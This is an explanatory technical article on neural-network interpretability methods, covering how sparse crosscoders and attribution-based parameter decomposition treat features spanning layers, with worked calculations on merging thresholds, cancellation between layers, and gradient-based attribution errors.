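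In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) applied the method to two five-layer models they had trained from scratch. One was an ordinary (dense) model, and the other was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs. A standard crosscoder classified many latents as shared even though their two decoder vectors had a cosine similarity near zero. The researchers concluded that the standard crosscoder overestimated sharing, and designated some latents as shared to correct this.

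Anthropic's ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 did not transfer, as it led to too many active latents and poor reconstructions. A ratio of about 0.7 was needed, possibly because independently trained models differ more than a model and its fine-tuned version do. In the final crosscoder, the designated shared latents had a cosine similarity of about 1. Other shared latents did not, and some had similarities near −1.

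The first of these findings follows from the method, which gives designated latents the same vector in both models. Low similarity between the vectors of the other latents doesn't show that those latents are falsely shared. The residual stream has no preferred axes, so two models trained separately have little reason to store the same concept in the same direction. If a shared latent is active for the same reason in both models, as Lindsey and colleagues assume, its decoder vectors could point in opposite directions. Requiring equal vectors may exclude most concepts that the two models share, which could be another reason the low ratio worked badly.

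Jiralerspong and Bricken do the reverse and reserve some latents for each model by fixing the other model's decoder vectors at zero. This design forces those latents to be exclusive, just as designated latents are forced to be shared. In either case, a researcher needs separate evidence about the models, which Latent Scaling could supply. For a designated latent, fitting $\beta$ to each model's activations would show whether the concept is similarly strong in both.

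### Running the test across layers

Latent Scaling needs to be modified before it can be applied to layers. The original test checks for the chat decoder vector's direction in the base model, which is reasonable when one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other. But directions often change across layers, so a concept found at layer 12 could persist at layer 16 in a new direction, and the original test would then wrongly confirm the layer-12 latent as layer-specific.

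One solution is to fit a whole vector instead of a single multiplier. For a latent with activation $f_j(x)$ and a target $y^l(x)$ at layer $l$, with the layer's average subtracted, the best-fitting vector is

$$v_j^l = \frac{\sum_x f_j(x)\, y^l(x)}{\sum_x f_j(x)^2}$$

The length of $v_j^l$, divided by the length of the corresponding vector in the latent's main layer, would replace $\nu$. As before, using the error as the target would test for shrinkage, and using the reconstruction would test for decoupling. Each layer would need the same scaling as in training. A free vector can also fit chance correlations, so the lengths should come from held-out data and be compared with those of known shared latents.

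A long fitted vector would be harder to interpret at a layer before the latent's own than at a layer after it. If a layer-12 latent has a long fitted vector at layer 16, the information has probably persisted, and the latent's near-zero decoder norm there is misleading. If a layer-16 latent has a long fitted vector at layer 12, layer 12 may already contain the concept, or it may contain only the inputs from which later layers compute it, since those inputs are present on the same tokens.

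There appears to be no published test of this kind. The layer-specific latents that Delisle and Tan found in Pythia-1.4B are obvious candidates for one, but they don't report checking whether the concepts were missing from the other layer. Demou and colleagues come closest, by measuring how much each latent's activation depends on each layer. But they were looking for the opposite mismatch, false sharing, which they distinguish from the false exclusives in model comparisons. They also left penalties on activation size for future work.

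The two-thirds figure from Gemma therefore can't be applied to layers. Persistence in the residual stream could make false exclusives more common there, particularly in earlier layers. But a concept that persists unchanged is active on the same tokens in both layers, so a shortage of latents favours one shared latent over two separate ones.

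## How does attribution-based parameter decomposition decide whether a component spans layers?

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) groups pieces of weights from different layers into one component if the network usually needs them on the same inputs. A limit on the number of active components favours grouping, but a penalty on the complexity of each active component discourages grouping pieces that the network often needs separately. Braun and colleagues introduced APD in January 2025 and tried it on several toy networks, two of which spread their computations over two layers.

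APD is more constrained than a crosscoder because its components must add up to the network's existing weights. If half of a computation is in layer 1 and half in layer 2, the halves stay where they are, but the constraint doesn't determine whether they form one component or two.

### One training step

APD starts with $C$ components, $P_1$ to $P_C$. Each is a random vector with as many entries as $\theta^*$, the vector of all the network's weights, so every component can have nonzero values in every layer. This takes a lot of memory. One of the two-layer networks has 100,000 weights in its MLPs, so with 200 components APD has to learn about 20 million numbers.

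The first of APD's three losses, faithfulness, is the mean squared difference between $\theta^*$ and the sum of all the components. The other two depend on which components matter for a particular input $x$:

1. Run the original network and calculate the gradient of each output with respect to each weight.
2. Use the gradients to calculate an attribution for each component, which estimates how much the output would change without it.
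3. Select the components with the largest attributions and set the rest to zero.
4. Run the network again with the sum of the selected components as its weights. The minimality loss is the difference between this output and the original one.
5. Add the simplicity loss, which penalises the selected components for their complexity.

Gradient descent then adjusts the components to reduce all three losses. The attribution of component $c$ is

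$$E_{c,o}(x) = g_o(x)\cdot P_c, \qquad A_c(x) = \sqrt{\text{mean}_o\; E_{c,o}(x)^2}$$

where $g_o(x)$ is the vector of gradients of output $o$ with respect to every weight in the original network, and the mean is over all the outputs. The dot product $g_o(x)\cdot P_c$ multiplies each weight in the component by the output's sensitivity to that weight and adds up the results. It covers every matrix in the network, so a component has a single attribution however many layers it spans, and contributions with opposite signs can cancel.

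A component that spans layers can rank higher than its real effect justifies, because attribution uses a gradient, which describes the effect of a tiny change rather than of removing the whole component. Take a network that multiplies its input by two weights in succession, $w_2 w_1 x$, where $w_1$, $w_2$ and $x$ all equal 1. A component that contains both weights has an attribution of 2, but removing it changes the output by only 1. If the two weights act in parallel instead, as in $w_1 x + w_2 x$, the attribution is again 2, which matches the effect of removing the component. This and the other worked examples in this section are calculations from the published formulas.

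Braun and colleagues select components with the same batch rule as BatchTopK autoencoders, with an average of $k$ active components per input. In some experiments they also train the second run to match some of the network's hidden activations, because components might otherwise produce the right output by a different computation.

As in a BatchTopK crosscoder, a selected component takes one place however many layers it covers. With only the faithfulness and minimality losses, APD could put all the weights into one component and select it every time. The simplicity loss is there to prevent this. It uses the rank of a matrix, which is the number of simple matrices needed to build it, where each simple matrix detects one direction and writes one direction. The ideal simplicity loss is the total rank of the active components:

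$$\sum_c s_c(x) \sum_l \text{rank}(P_{c,l})$$

where $s_c(x)$ is 1 for a selected component and 0 for the rest. Rank is a whole number and gives no useful gradient, so in practice APD penalises a matrix's singular values, which are the strengths of its simple parts. It raises each one to a power $p$ of at most 1 and adds them up.

### When two pieces merge

Braun and colleagues derive these losses from a principle called minimum description length, according to which the best explanation is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down. For one input, the length is

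$$\sum_c \|A_c(x)\|_0 \left(\log_2 C + \alpha \sum_l \text{rank}(P_{c,l})\right)$$

where $\|A_c(x)\|_0$ is 1 if the component has any attribution and 0 otherwise. It takes $\log_2 C$ bits to say which of the $C$ components is active, and $\alpha$ bits of attribution for each unit of its rank.

Consider two rank-one pieces in different layers. The network needs each of them on $n$ inputs, and on a fraction $q$ of those it needs both. As separate components, they take a total of

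$$2n\,(\log_2 C + \alpha)$$

bits. A merged component has rank two and is active whenever the network needs either piece, which happens on $n(2-q)$ inputs. Its total is

$$n(2-q)(\log_2 C + 2\alpha)$$

The merged version is shorter if

$$q > \frac{2\alpha}{\log_2 C + 2\alpha}$$

With 1,024 components and $\alpha = 5$, the threshold is one half. Other values give:

| Bits per attribution, $\alpha$ | Threshold with 1,024 components | Threshold with about a million components |
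|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

A larger set of components lowers the threshold, because naming each active component takes more bits and merging saves one name.

According to Braun and colleagues, APD returns the original network as a single component when $\alpha = 0$. This fits the threshold of zero, at which any two pieces that the network ever uses together will merge. A chain of such overlaps probably links all the pieces of a real network. They also write that every component becomes rank one as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. The threshold approaches 1 but never reaches it, so two pieces that always occur together still merge at any finite $\alpha$. Merging them saves $\log_2 C$ bits per use and adds no rank.

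The threshold changes if one piece is needed more often than the other. Suppose the network always needs a piece in layer 5 for some concept, and needs a second piece in layer 6 on a fraction $r$ of those occasions. Merging is then better if

$$r > \frac{\alpha}{\log_2 C + \alpha}$$

which is one third with the same numbers. A crosscoder can also use one latent for joint occurrences and another for layer 5 alone. APD can't easily do this, because the two components would both contain the layer-5 piece and their sum would include it twice. A third component containing the negative of that piece would correct the sum, but it would have as large an attribution as the piece itself and would count as active too.

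The same rule can merge things that a person would keep apart. In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Filan (2025) asked Sharkey, one of APD's developers, what the method would do with a car. The steering wheel and the speedometer are both in use whenever the car is moving, so treating them as one component requires no extra machinery and reduces the number of components. Sharkey replied that it depends on which function of the car you want to explain. If you only want to get from A to B, you may be able to remove the speedometer. The brakes are easier to separate from the engine because a driver often needs only the engine. Sharkey agreed that APD needs varied data, including cases that make it possible to distinguish the mechanisms. He also accepts that APD might return the whole network if the network uses all its mechanisms on every input.

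Filan also asked whether APD might simply make each layer a component. Sharkey's answer was that this works only if every input uses everything in every layer. Suppose a network has three layers, each made of two halves of rank 10, and that half of the inputs use the first half of every layer while the other inputs use the second. With 1,024 components and $\alpha = 5$, the description lengths per input are:

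| Components | Active components | Active rank | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each layer | 3 | 60 | 330 |
| One for each half-layer | 3 | 30 | 180 |
| One for each kind of input, spanning all three layers | 1 | 30 | 160 |

Most of the improvement comes from separating mechanisms that the network doesn't use together. Joining the matching halves across layers saves a further 20 bits.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues later used a similar trade-off to group pieces of a language model's weights after training.

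### Why layers remain "slightly privileged"

APD's simplicity loss adds up ranks over weight matrices, much as the summed-norm penalty adds up decoder norms over layers. If two pieces in different layers always occur together, this loss is the same whether they belong to one component or two. The limit on active components then favours merging them, because one component counts less towards the limit than two.

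Inside a single matrix, though, ranks don't always add. Suppose a network uses ten neurons in one MLP to compute a function of one input. The component's part of the MLP's input matrix maps one direction to the ten neurons, and its part of the output matrix maps the ten neurons to one direction. Each part has rank one, so the total is two. If another network computes the same function with five neurons in each of two MLPs, the component has a rank-one part in each of four matrices, so the total is four. With the earlier numbers, the first component takes 20 bits and the second takes 30.

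Braun and colleagues acknowledge this problem, writing that layers are "still slightly privileged". They want the result to depend only on the network's algorithm, but rank is defined only relative to a particular set of matrices. Components that span many layers may therefore be harder for APD to identify. Sharkey likewise told Filan that the measure privileges layers, and was open to replacing it.

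Splitting a computation between two layers raises the penalty less when APD penalises singular values than it would if APD counted ranks. Suppose all ten neurons contribute equally and the weights are scaled so that each of the two matrices in the one-layer version has a singular value of 1. The penalty is then 2. Splitting the neurons between two layers leaves four matrices with singular values of about 0.71, which raises the penalty to 2.83 at $p = 1$, an increase of 41%. The increase is 46% at $p = 0.9$, and it would be 100% if ranks were counted. In crosscoders, the summed norm is also 41% larger than the concatenated norm for a latent with equal decoder norms in two layers. In effect, APD combines a computation's neurons like a concatenated norm within each matrix, but like a summed norm across matrices.

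This has a limited effect on a decomposition. APD can't avoid the penalty by moving the five neurons from layer 2 to layer 1, because the components must add up to the original weights. If the network always depends on both groups of neurons together, they can still merge despite the higher total rank.

The privilege matters when the network sometimes needs one group without the other, for example when one group is active only for large inputs. If both groups are in the same layer and detect and write the same directions, merging them adds no rank, so APD merges them if their uses overlap at all. If the groups are in different layers, each has rank two, and with 1,024 components and $\alpha = 5$ they merge only if they occur together on more than two thirds of their uses. APD could therefore find one component when the groups share a layer and two when they don't, even if the neurons and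 their pattern of use are the same.

Braun and colleagues suggest looking for a measure of complexity that doesn't depend on how a network divides its work into layers. They mention a variant of the local learning coefficient, which measures how freely the weights can vary without making the network worse, but they call the idea speculative.

### Penalising attributions instead of selecting components

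APD doesn't have to select a fixed number of components. Braun and colleagues also tried a version that penalises attributions directly, with a minimality loss of

$$\sum_c |A_c(x)|^{p_1}$$

where $p_1$ is at most 1. The simplicity loss in this version multiplies each component's complexity by the same power of its attribution. An advantage is that nobody has to choose $k$. In early experiments it worked less well than selecting the top components, and they report that they don't know why and didn't explore it thoroughly.

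One possible reason is that this version can discourage merging even when two pieces always occur together. Suppose two pieces in different layers have the same effect on the same output. Each has an attribution of 1 and a complexity of 1, so together they have an attribution of 2 and a complexity of 2:

| Power $p_1$ | Minimality, separate | Minimality, merged | Simplicity, separate | Simplicity, merged |
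|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

A power close to zero approximates the ideal loss and makes merging better, but the gradients become very steep near zero, which can make training unstable. At a power of 1, merging doubles the simplicity loss and doesn't reduce the minimality loss. For powers in between, whether merging is better depends on how much weight each loss has.

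Selecting a fixed number of components avoids this calculation but also removes the explicit merging threshold. The number selected now has much of the influence over merging that $\alpha$ and $\log_2 C$ have in the ideal loss. If too few are selected, APD can lower its loss by combining unrelated computations. If too many are selected, it can divide one computation among several components with little effect on the loss. At $p = 0.9$, splitting a rank-one piece into two half-strength copies raises its simplicity penalty by about 7%, and at $p = 1$ the penalty doesn't change.

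### One hundred functions in two layers

The main cross-layer test uses a network with 100 inputs. Each input is zero 99% of the time and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. For every input $x_i$, the network should return $x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$. A fixed random matrix maps the inputs into a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions, and two MLPs with 25 neurons each then add their outputs to the stream. The method decomposes only the MLP weights.

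The trained network has 50 neurons for 100 functions. It uses several neurons for each function and shares neurons between functions, although it could have computed half of the functions exactly and ignored the rest. To see which neurons matter for function $i$, Braun and colleagues multiplied how strongly each neuron responds to input $i$ by how strongly it affects output $i$. For a typical function, the important neurons were in both layers.

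For each input, APD found a component that used roughly the same neurons as the original network, in both MLPs. The components had more imperfections than those from a similar network with all 50 neurons in one layer. In particular, more of them handled the computations for two inputs instead of one.

Braun and colleagues then removed half of the components at random. The output stayed close to the original if the components responsible for the active inputs remained, but the error was much larger if they didn't. This is good evidence that the components are specialised, but it doesn't test whether a component's parts in the two layers belong together, because removing the component removes both parts.

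The choice of $k$ also strongly influenced the result. On average, one of the 100 inputs is active per example, and $k$ was 1.28, so a batch of 256 examples had about 256 active inputs and allowed about 328 component activations. If every function had a separate component in each of the two layers, the batch would need about 512 activations. APD had enough components for this, 200 for 100 functions in two layers, but $k$ didn't allow enough of them to be active.

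The experiment therefore shows that APD can find components that span layers when $k$ is set to suit them, but not that it would find them on its own. With $k$ at about 2.6, layer-specific components would also fit, with the same simplicity penalty as merged ones. Sharkey told Filan that his team chose $k$ by searching for values that gave the known mechanisms, which isn't possible for a network whose mechanisms are unknown.

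Even near the right value, $k$ involves a trade-off. With $k = 1.28$, a batch has about 72 spare places on average, and APD used some of them to divide a single function among several components. With $k$ lowered to 1, APD divided fewer functions, but about half of all batches had more active inputs than places, and more components fully represented two functions. In a summary of the work, Apollo Research also attributes this mixing of functions to the fixed number of places.

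Limiting each component to rank one in each matrix largely solved both problems. Such a component can't fully represent two functions, since that would take a higher rank, and at $k = 1.28$ it almost always represented a whole function. A component can still have a part in every matrix, so the limit restricts how much it can do within a layer but not how many layers it can span. The limit suits this network because each function needs only rank one per matrix. Sharkey gives the days of the week as an example that would need a higher rank, since language models seem to represent them as points on a circle in two dimensions.

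### A network built by hand

In the second test, Braun and colleagues chose the weights themselves, so they knew which weights belonged together. The network receives a number $x$ between 0 and 5 and four switches, each of which is on 5% of the time. Each switch turns on a different function of $x$, a random combination of a sine and a cosine, and the network adds up the functions that are on. It approximates each function with straight-line segments, using ten neurons dedicated to that function and usually spread over both MLPs.

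The ideal decomposition has four components, one for each function. APD came close in the published example. Most of the weights in each component belonged to one function, and the selected components reproduced the network's output almost perfectly. However, Braun and colleagues describe the example as cherry-picked from many runs. Small changes in the training settings led to very different results, and they suspect this happened because the network was built by hand instead of trained. Sharkey also blamed the gradient-based attributions, which didn't work well on this network even though it looks simple.

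For two of the functions, the decomposition wrongly assigned the output weights in one of the MLPs to other functions' components. Braun and colleagues suggest that this happened either because training on this network is generally difficult or because the simplicity loss penalises a component too heavily for having only a few weights in a layer.

The second explanation is plausible because all the network's neurons write to a single number, so an MLP's output matrix has rank one however many functions use it. Suppose two functions have output weights with lengths of 3 and 4 in that matrix. In separate components, their singular values add up to 7, but in one component the singular value is 5, because the two sets of weights belong to different neurons and their lengths combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle. Moving one function's output weights into the other's component therefore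 reduces the simplicity loss, although the first function then needs both components to produce its full output. The faithfulness loss prevents weights from moving between layers, so no similar reduction is possible there.

### What the toy networks can prove

For the network with 100 functions, the decomposition assumed to be correct is itself in doubt. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina et al., 2026) re-examines the one-layer version. The random matrix that maps the inputs into the residual stream gives them directions that are only nearly at right angles, so a little of every input leaks into every other output. The MLP can lower its error by correcting this leakage as well as by computing the functions.

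Separating the two tasks showed that the leakage explained the network's apparent success. Without leakage, a network with 50 neurons did no better on these sparse inputs than one that computes 50 functions perfectly and ignores the other 50. A network trained with leakage lost its advantage as soon as training continued without it. Up to a point, more leakage meant a lower error. The neurons also aligned mostly with about 50 directions determined by the leakage, not by the individual functions.

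APD's result still means something, because the trained network does respond to all 100 inputs, at roughly 70% of the correct strength, and APD's components match the weights behind each response. But if the network's real mechanisms are ways of correcting leakage, 100 separate functions may be the wrong standard for judging a decomposition. Bhagat and colleagues studied only the one-layer network, but the two-layer network probably has the same problem, since it has the same task and the same kind of random matrix.

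The correct decomposition of the hand-built network is more certain, but its functions use only 40 neurons and share none of them. The network tests whether APD can collect weights from different layers, but it lacks the overlap between mechanisms that makes real networks hard to decompose. Neither network includes attention, and in both, the two layers mostly contribute side by side to a final sum. They therefore provide little evidence about chains of steps in which layer 2 depends on a result from layer 1, where gradient attributions are most likely to overestimate a component's effect.

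APD is also hard to scale. Later in 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues, three of whom had worked on APD, wrote that it recovered the known mechanisms only within a very narrow range of settings, and they proposed a successor. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey, describes the scalability of parameter decomposition in general as still under evaluation.

Better test networks may now be available. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports that a similar one-layer network does seem to compute more functions than it has neurons when trained on the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. A two-layer version would test APD more fairly, particularly if researchers chose $k$ without knowing how many functions there were.

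## What happens to the penalty when contributions from different layers cancel?

Cancellation affects a penalty only if the method adds contributions together before measuring their size. APD's attributions do this, so two parts with opposite effects can have zero attribution when combined into one component. A crosscoder takes the decoder norms before adding them, which removes the sign, so it still penalizes a feature that one layer writes and a later layer erases, though the amount depends on which activations the crosscoder reconstructs.

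### Merging parts with opposite effects

Suppose two pieces of a network's weights, one in layer 1 and one in layer 4, contribute $a$ and $b$ to a single output. APD sums contributions over all layers before squaring, so a component that contains both pieces has an attribution of $|a+b|$. If the pieces are separate components, their attributions are $|a|$ and $|b|$. The table compares this signed sum with three other possible rules. Its figures, like the other worked examples in this section, are calculated from the formulas and are not published results.

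| Rule | (1, 1) merged | (1, 1) split | (1, −1) merged | (1, −1) split | (1, −0.8) merged | (1, −0.8) split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| Signed sum to the power 0.5 | 1.41 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.45 | 1.89 |
| Sum of magnitudes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Root of summed squares | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 1.28 | 1.80 |

Under the two signed rules, merging opposed parts greatly lowers the penalty. With the signed sum at a power of 1, merging lowers the penalty only when the parts oppose each other. With the sum of magnitudes, merging never changes the penalty. With the root of summed squares, merging lowers the penalty by about 29% whether or not the parts agree, as it does with the concatenated norm for a latent that covers two layers equally.

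Cancellation also requires the two parts to affect the same output. If one part adds 1 to the first of two outputs and the other subtracts 1 from the second, nothing cancels. APD averages the squares over outputs, so the merged attribution is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1^2 + (-1)^2}{2}} = 1$$

and the separate attributions are 0.71 each, or 1.41 in total. The signed sum now behaves like the root of summed squares. With many outputs, the result depends on the angle between the two parts' lists of effects. For lists of equal length with a cosine similarity of $c$, merging multiplies the total attribution by $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$, which is 1 for identical effects, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 0 for exact opposites.

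A language model has tens of thousands of outputs, one for each possible next token, so two unrelated mechanisms are unlikely to cancel on all of them. But if layer 4 removes exactly the vector that layer 1 added, and no layer in between uses it, the two contributions cancel on every output.

### Penalising attributions and ranking them

How much cancellation matters depends on the version of APD. In the version that penalises attributions directly, merging two rank-one parts with attributions of 1 and −1 reduces the minimality loss and the simplicity loss from 2 to 0 each at a power of 1, because both losses shrink with the attribution. Merging parts with attributions of 1 and 1 instead raises the sum of the two losses, as in the earlier example.

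Merging can give a lower total even when the parts cancel on only some inputs. Suppose they cancel on a fraction $q$ of the inputs that use the first part, and on the rest only the first part has any effect. If the two losses have equal weight, the average total is $2+2q$ for separate components and $3(1-q)$ for a merged one, so merging gives the lower total when $q$ exceeds one fifth. The faithfulness loss can't prevent this, because the components add up to the same weights either way.

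The main version of APD uses attributions only to rank components. A merged component with an attribution of zero ranks last, so APD leaves it out when it runs the network again. If the parts really cancel, the output is still correct and the component has taken up none of the available places. If the parts are separate components, each has an attribution of 1, and they may take up two places. If APD selects only one of them, the output is wrong. So ranking can also favour merging opposed parts, but only when places are scarce.

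Ranking has one safeguard that the penalty on attributions lacks. If a component has a large effect but an attribution close to zero, the second run leaves it out and produces the wrong output, which raises the minimality loss. This safeguard is imperfect because the resulting gradient reaches only the components that took part in the run, so the omitted component isn't adjusted directly on that input.

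Braun and colleagues anticipated a related problem in which two separate components both matter but cancel each other. In their example, the components are built from a large set of specialist networks unrelated to the original network. The difference between the original's weights and the sum of the specialists' weights is spread evenly over the set. The resulting components add up to the original network, and one specialist at a time may be enough to reproduce its output, yet they reveal nothing about how the original works. To exclude such cases, they propose a stricter definition of inactive components, which requires the output to stay the same when these components are only partly removed, in any combination.

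This definition doesn't help with cancellation inside a component. Halving a merged component whose parts contribute 1 and −1 leaves 0.5 and −0.5, which still add up to zero if the parts act side by side.

A simpler remedy would be to take the size of each layer's contribution and then add up the sizes. APD already multiplies weights by gradients separately in each layer, so this would need no extra runs of the network. It would make merging neutral, as in the table's third row. But a component would then have a high attribution even on inputs where its parts cancel completely and removing it changes nothing.

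*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses a rule of this kind for a different purpose. It adds a penalty on how strongly different latents affect the same MLP neuron. For each neuron and input, it averages

$$\left|u_j \left(W_{in}\, d_j\right)_k\right|$$

over every latent $j$ except the one with the largest contribution, where $u_j$ is the latent's activation, $d_j$ is its decoder vector just before the MLP, and $W_{in}$ maps that vector to neuron $k$. If two latents contribute 3 and −3 to a neuron, their sum is zero and the neuron receives nothing from them, but the penalty still includes a contribution of 3.

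In a crosscoder trained on 17 places in TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, the largest latent accounted for 30% of the total size of contributions to a neuron without the penalty. Adding the penalty raised this share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error. So measuring the sizes of contributions before adding them can work in a training loss, at least on small models. However, these experiments concern latents that contribute to the same neuron, not parts of a component in different layers.

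### A feature that one layer writes and another erases

Decoder norms are lengths, so they can't be negative and can't cancel. But crosscoders can reconstruct either the residual stream after each layer or only what each layer adds to it.

Suppose layer 1 writes a feature of strength 1 and layer 4 erases it. The feature's strengths in the residual stream after layers 1 to 4 are 1, 1, 1 and 0. In the layer outputs they are 1, 0, 0 and −1. The table compares this with a feature that stays unchanged and one that layer 4 doubles:

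| What layer 4 does | Norms in residual stream | Summed norm | Norms in layer outputs | Summed norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the feature alone | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Erases it | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2 |
| Doubles it | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 5 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2 |

Erasing the feature lowers the penalty for a crosscoder on the residual stream, because the crosscoder has less to reconstruct. Erasure raises the penalty for a crosscoder on layer outputs, which has to reconstruct the erasure as well. The concatenated norm also falls in the residual stream, from 2 to 1.73, and rises in the layer outputs, from 1 to 1.41.

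The feature also appears in different layers in the two crosscoders. In the residual stream, the latent covers three neighbouring layers and then stops, and its decoder norms don't indicate that layer 4 acted on the feature. In the layer outputs, the latent covers layers 1 and 4 but not 2 or 3. Its norms there are the same whether layer 4 erased the feature or doubled it, so a researcher has to compare the directions of the decoder vectors to tell which happened. A cosine similarity near −1 means that the later layer removed what the earlier one wrote.

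The summed-norm penalty can hide partial erasure in layer outputs. Suppose layer 4 removes a fifth of the feature, with $\lambda = 0.5$ and an activation of 1 as in the earlier shrinkage examples. The penalty eliminates any part weaker than 0.25, so the −0.2 in layer 4's output disappears from the dictionary. In the residual stream, the feature's strength falls from 1 to 0.8 and its decoder norms fall from 0.75 to 0.55, so the dictionary still shows the drop, but as about 27% instead of 20%.

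### When a small gradient hides a large effect

In the examples so far, the attributions were correct and the parts really did cancel. But an attribution computed from a gradient can also be near zero for a component whose removal would change the output substantially. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in a method called attribution patching.

Attribution patching approximates a more reliable but slower test, activation patching. In activation patching, researchers run a model on a prompt such as "City: Barcelona, Country:", replace one activation with its value from a similar prompt about Beijing, and measure how much less likely the model is to predict "Spain". Each activation needs its own run, and Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion of them on a 1,024-token prompt, counting each neuron separately at each token. Attribution patching estimates the effect of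 each replacement by multiplying the difference between the two activation values by the gradient. It needs only two forward runs and one backward run to do this for every activation.

A neuron can affect the output directly, through what it adds to the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers that respond to it. Suppose its direct effect is 10 and its indirect effect is −9, for a true total of 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is $10 - 9.9 = 0.1$, which is 90% too small.

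Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward run once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient that passes through that layer's output. It then combines the sizes of the resulting estimates:

$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left|\hat{I}_\ell(n)\right|$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $\hat{I}_\ell(n)$ is the estimated effect of neuron $n$ with layer $\ell$ blocked. The division is by $L-1$ because blocking the neuron's own layer always gives zero.

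In a 12-layer network, suppose the neuron is in layer 3 and its whole indirect effect passes through layer 8. Blocking layer 8 removes the cancellation and gives an estimate of 10. Blocking layer 3 gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.1. The combined estimate is 1.0, which matches the true effect only by coincidence, but the neuron is no longer hidden. In a 48-layer network, the estimate for the same neuron would be about 0.31, because a larger share of the backward runs leave the cancellation in place.

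On the Barcelona prompt in Pythia-12B, GradDrop ranked three important neurons much higher than attribution patching, which had missed them. For two of them, the direct effect was about 5 and 12 times the total effect, so later layers must have offset most of it. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between different indirect paths.

GradDrop requires $L$ extra backward runs, or about half that if intermediate results are reused. Kramár and colleagues found that it helps less when they average over many prompts, because this kind of cancellation depends heavily on the prompt. They recommend ordinary attribution patching for neurons studied over a whole set of prompts.

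APD also trains on many inputs, so accidental cancellations on single inputs may matter little, but averaging over inputs won't help if one layer routinely offsets another. GradDrop would help only slightly with the merged component from the first table. If its parts contribute 1 and −1 in layers 1 and 4 of a four-layer network, GradDrop would raise the merged attribution from 0 to 0.67, compared with a total of 2 for separate components. In a 48-layer network, the merged attribution would rise to only 0.04.

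Integrated gradients address a different weakness by averaging the gradient along a path from the ablated state to the original one, rather than using its value at one point. In the earlier example of two weights in succession, the ordinary gradient gave an attribution of 2 for a true effect of 1. Scaling both weights by $t$ makes the output $t^2$, whose gradient is $2t$, and the average of $2t$ from 0 to 1 is 1, the true effect.

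Braun and colleagues suggest integrated gradients as a possible improvement to APD. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding circuits in language models, includes a version that follows a straight line between activations on two prompts. Integrated gradients can reveal an effect that a single gradient misses, as in Kramár and colleagues' example. But they can't separate parts that cancel, because two parts worth 1 and −1 throughout the path still average to zero.

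Cancellation can also occur between token positions. In a study of how circuits vary between inputs, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that summing signed attributions over positions retained 87% to 93% of their total size. The loss from cancellation is usually too small to make an important connection look unimportant. The same comparison over layers would show how much APD's signed sum loses. There is reason to expect a larger loss over layers, because some models' layers systematically oppose each other.

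### Layers that correct their neighbours

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between what each pair of layers adds to the residual stream, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the contributions of neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, and sometimes as low as −0.4. Two random vectors with as many dimensions as Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream would typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero. Contributions from layers further apart were mostly unrelated or slightly aligned.

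If the contributions of two neighbouring layers are equally long, a similarity of −0.2 means the second layer offsets about a fifth of what the first wrote. This cancellation was strongest in the first two thirds of each model and absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%, so models learn it rather than getting it automatically from stacking layers.

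Patrawala and colleagues tested whether the second layer responds to the first by changing the size of the first layer's contribution before it reached the second. Doubling the contribution produced a stronger correction. When they removed it, the second layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing contribution, which partly restored it. Both results suggest a causal link, although removing a whole layer's contribution puts the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use.

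The correction is also selective. Patrawala and colleagues estimated how the second layer responds to small changes along the 50 directions that made up the largest share of the first layer's contribution. Among pairs of layers that opposed each other, many of these directions had a response near −1, meaning the second layer completely reversed the change. Another group had a response near 0.5, meaning it reinforced the change. But the 50 directions accounted for only a little over 15% of the variance in the first layer's contribution, so most of that contribution could behave differently.

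They propose that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the first two. They say they haven't tested this. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026), which studies the same opposition in models with gated MLPs (MLPs that multiply two signals together), describes it as damping averaged over directions. That average could include strong reversals in a few directions or mild damping in all of them, which would affect learned components differently.

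If layers do write candidate features that the next layer removes, a crosscoder on the residual stream would represent such a feature as a layer-specific latent, because it is present after only one layer. A crosscoder on layer outputs would represent the same feature as a latent shared by the two layers. Whether the feature is labelled layer-specific or shared would depend on which activations the researchers chose to reconstruct.

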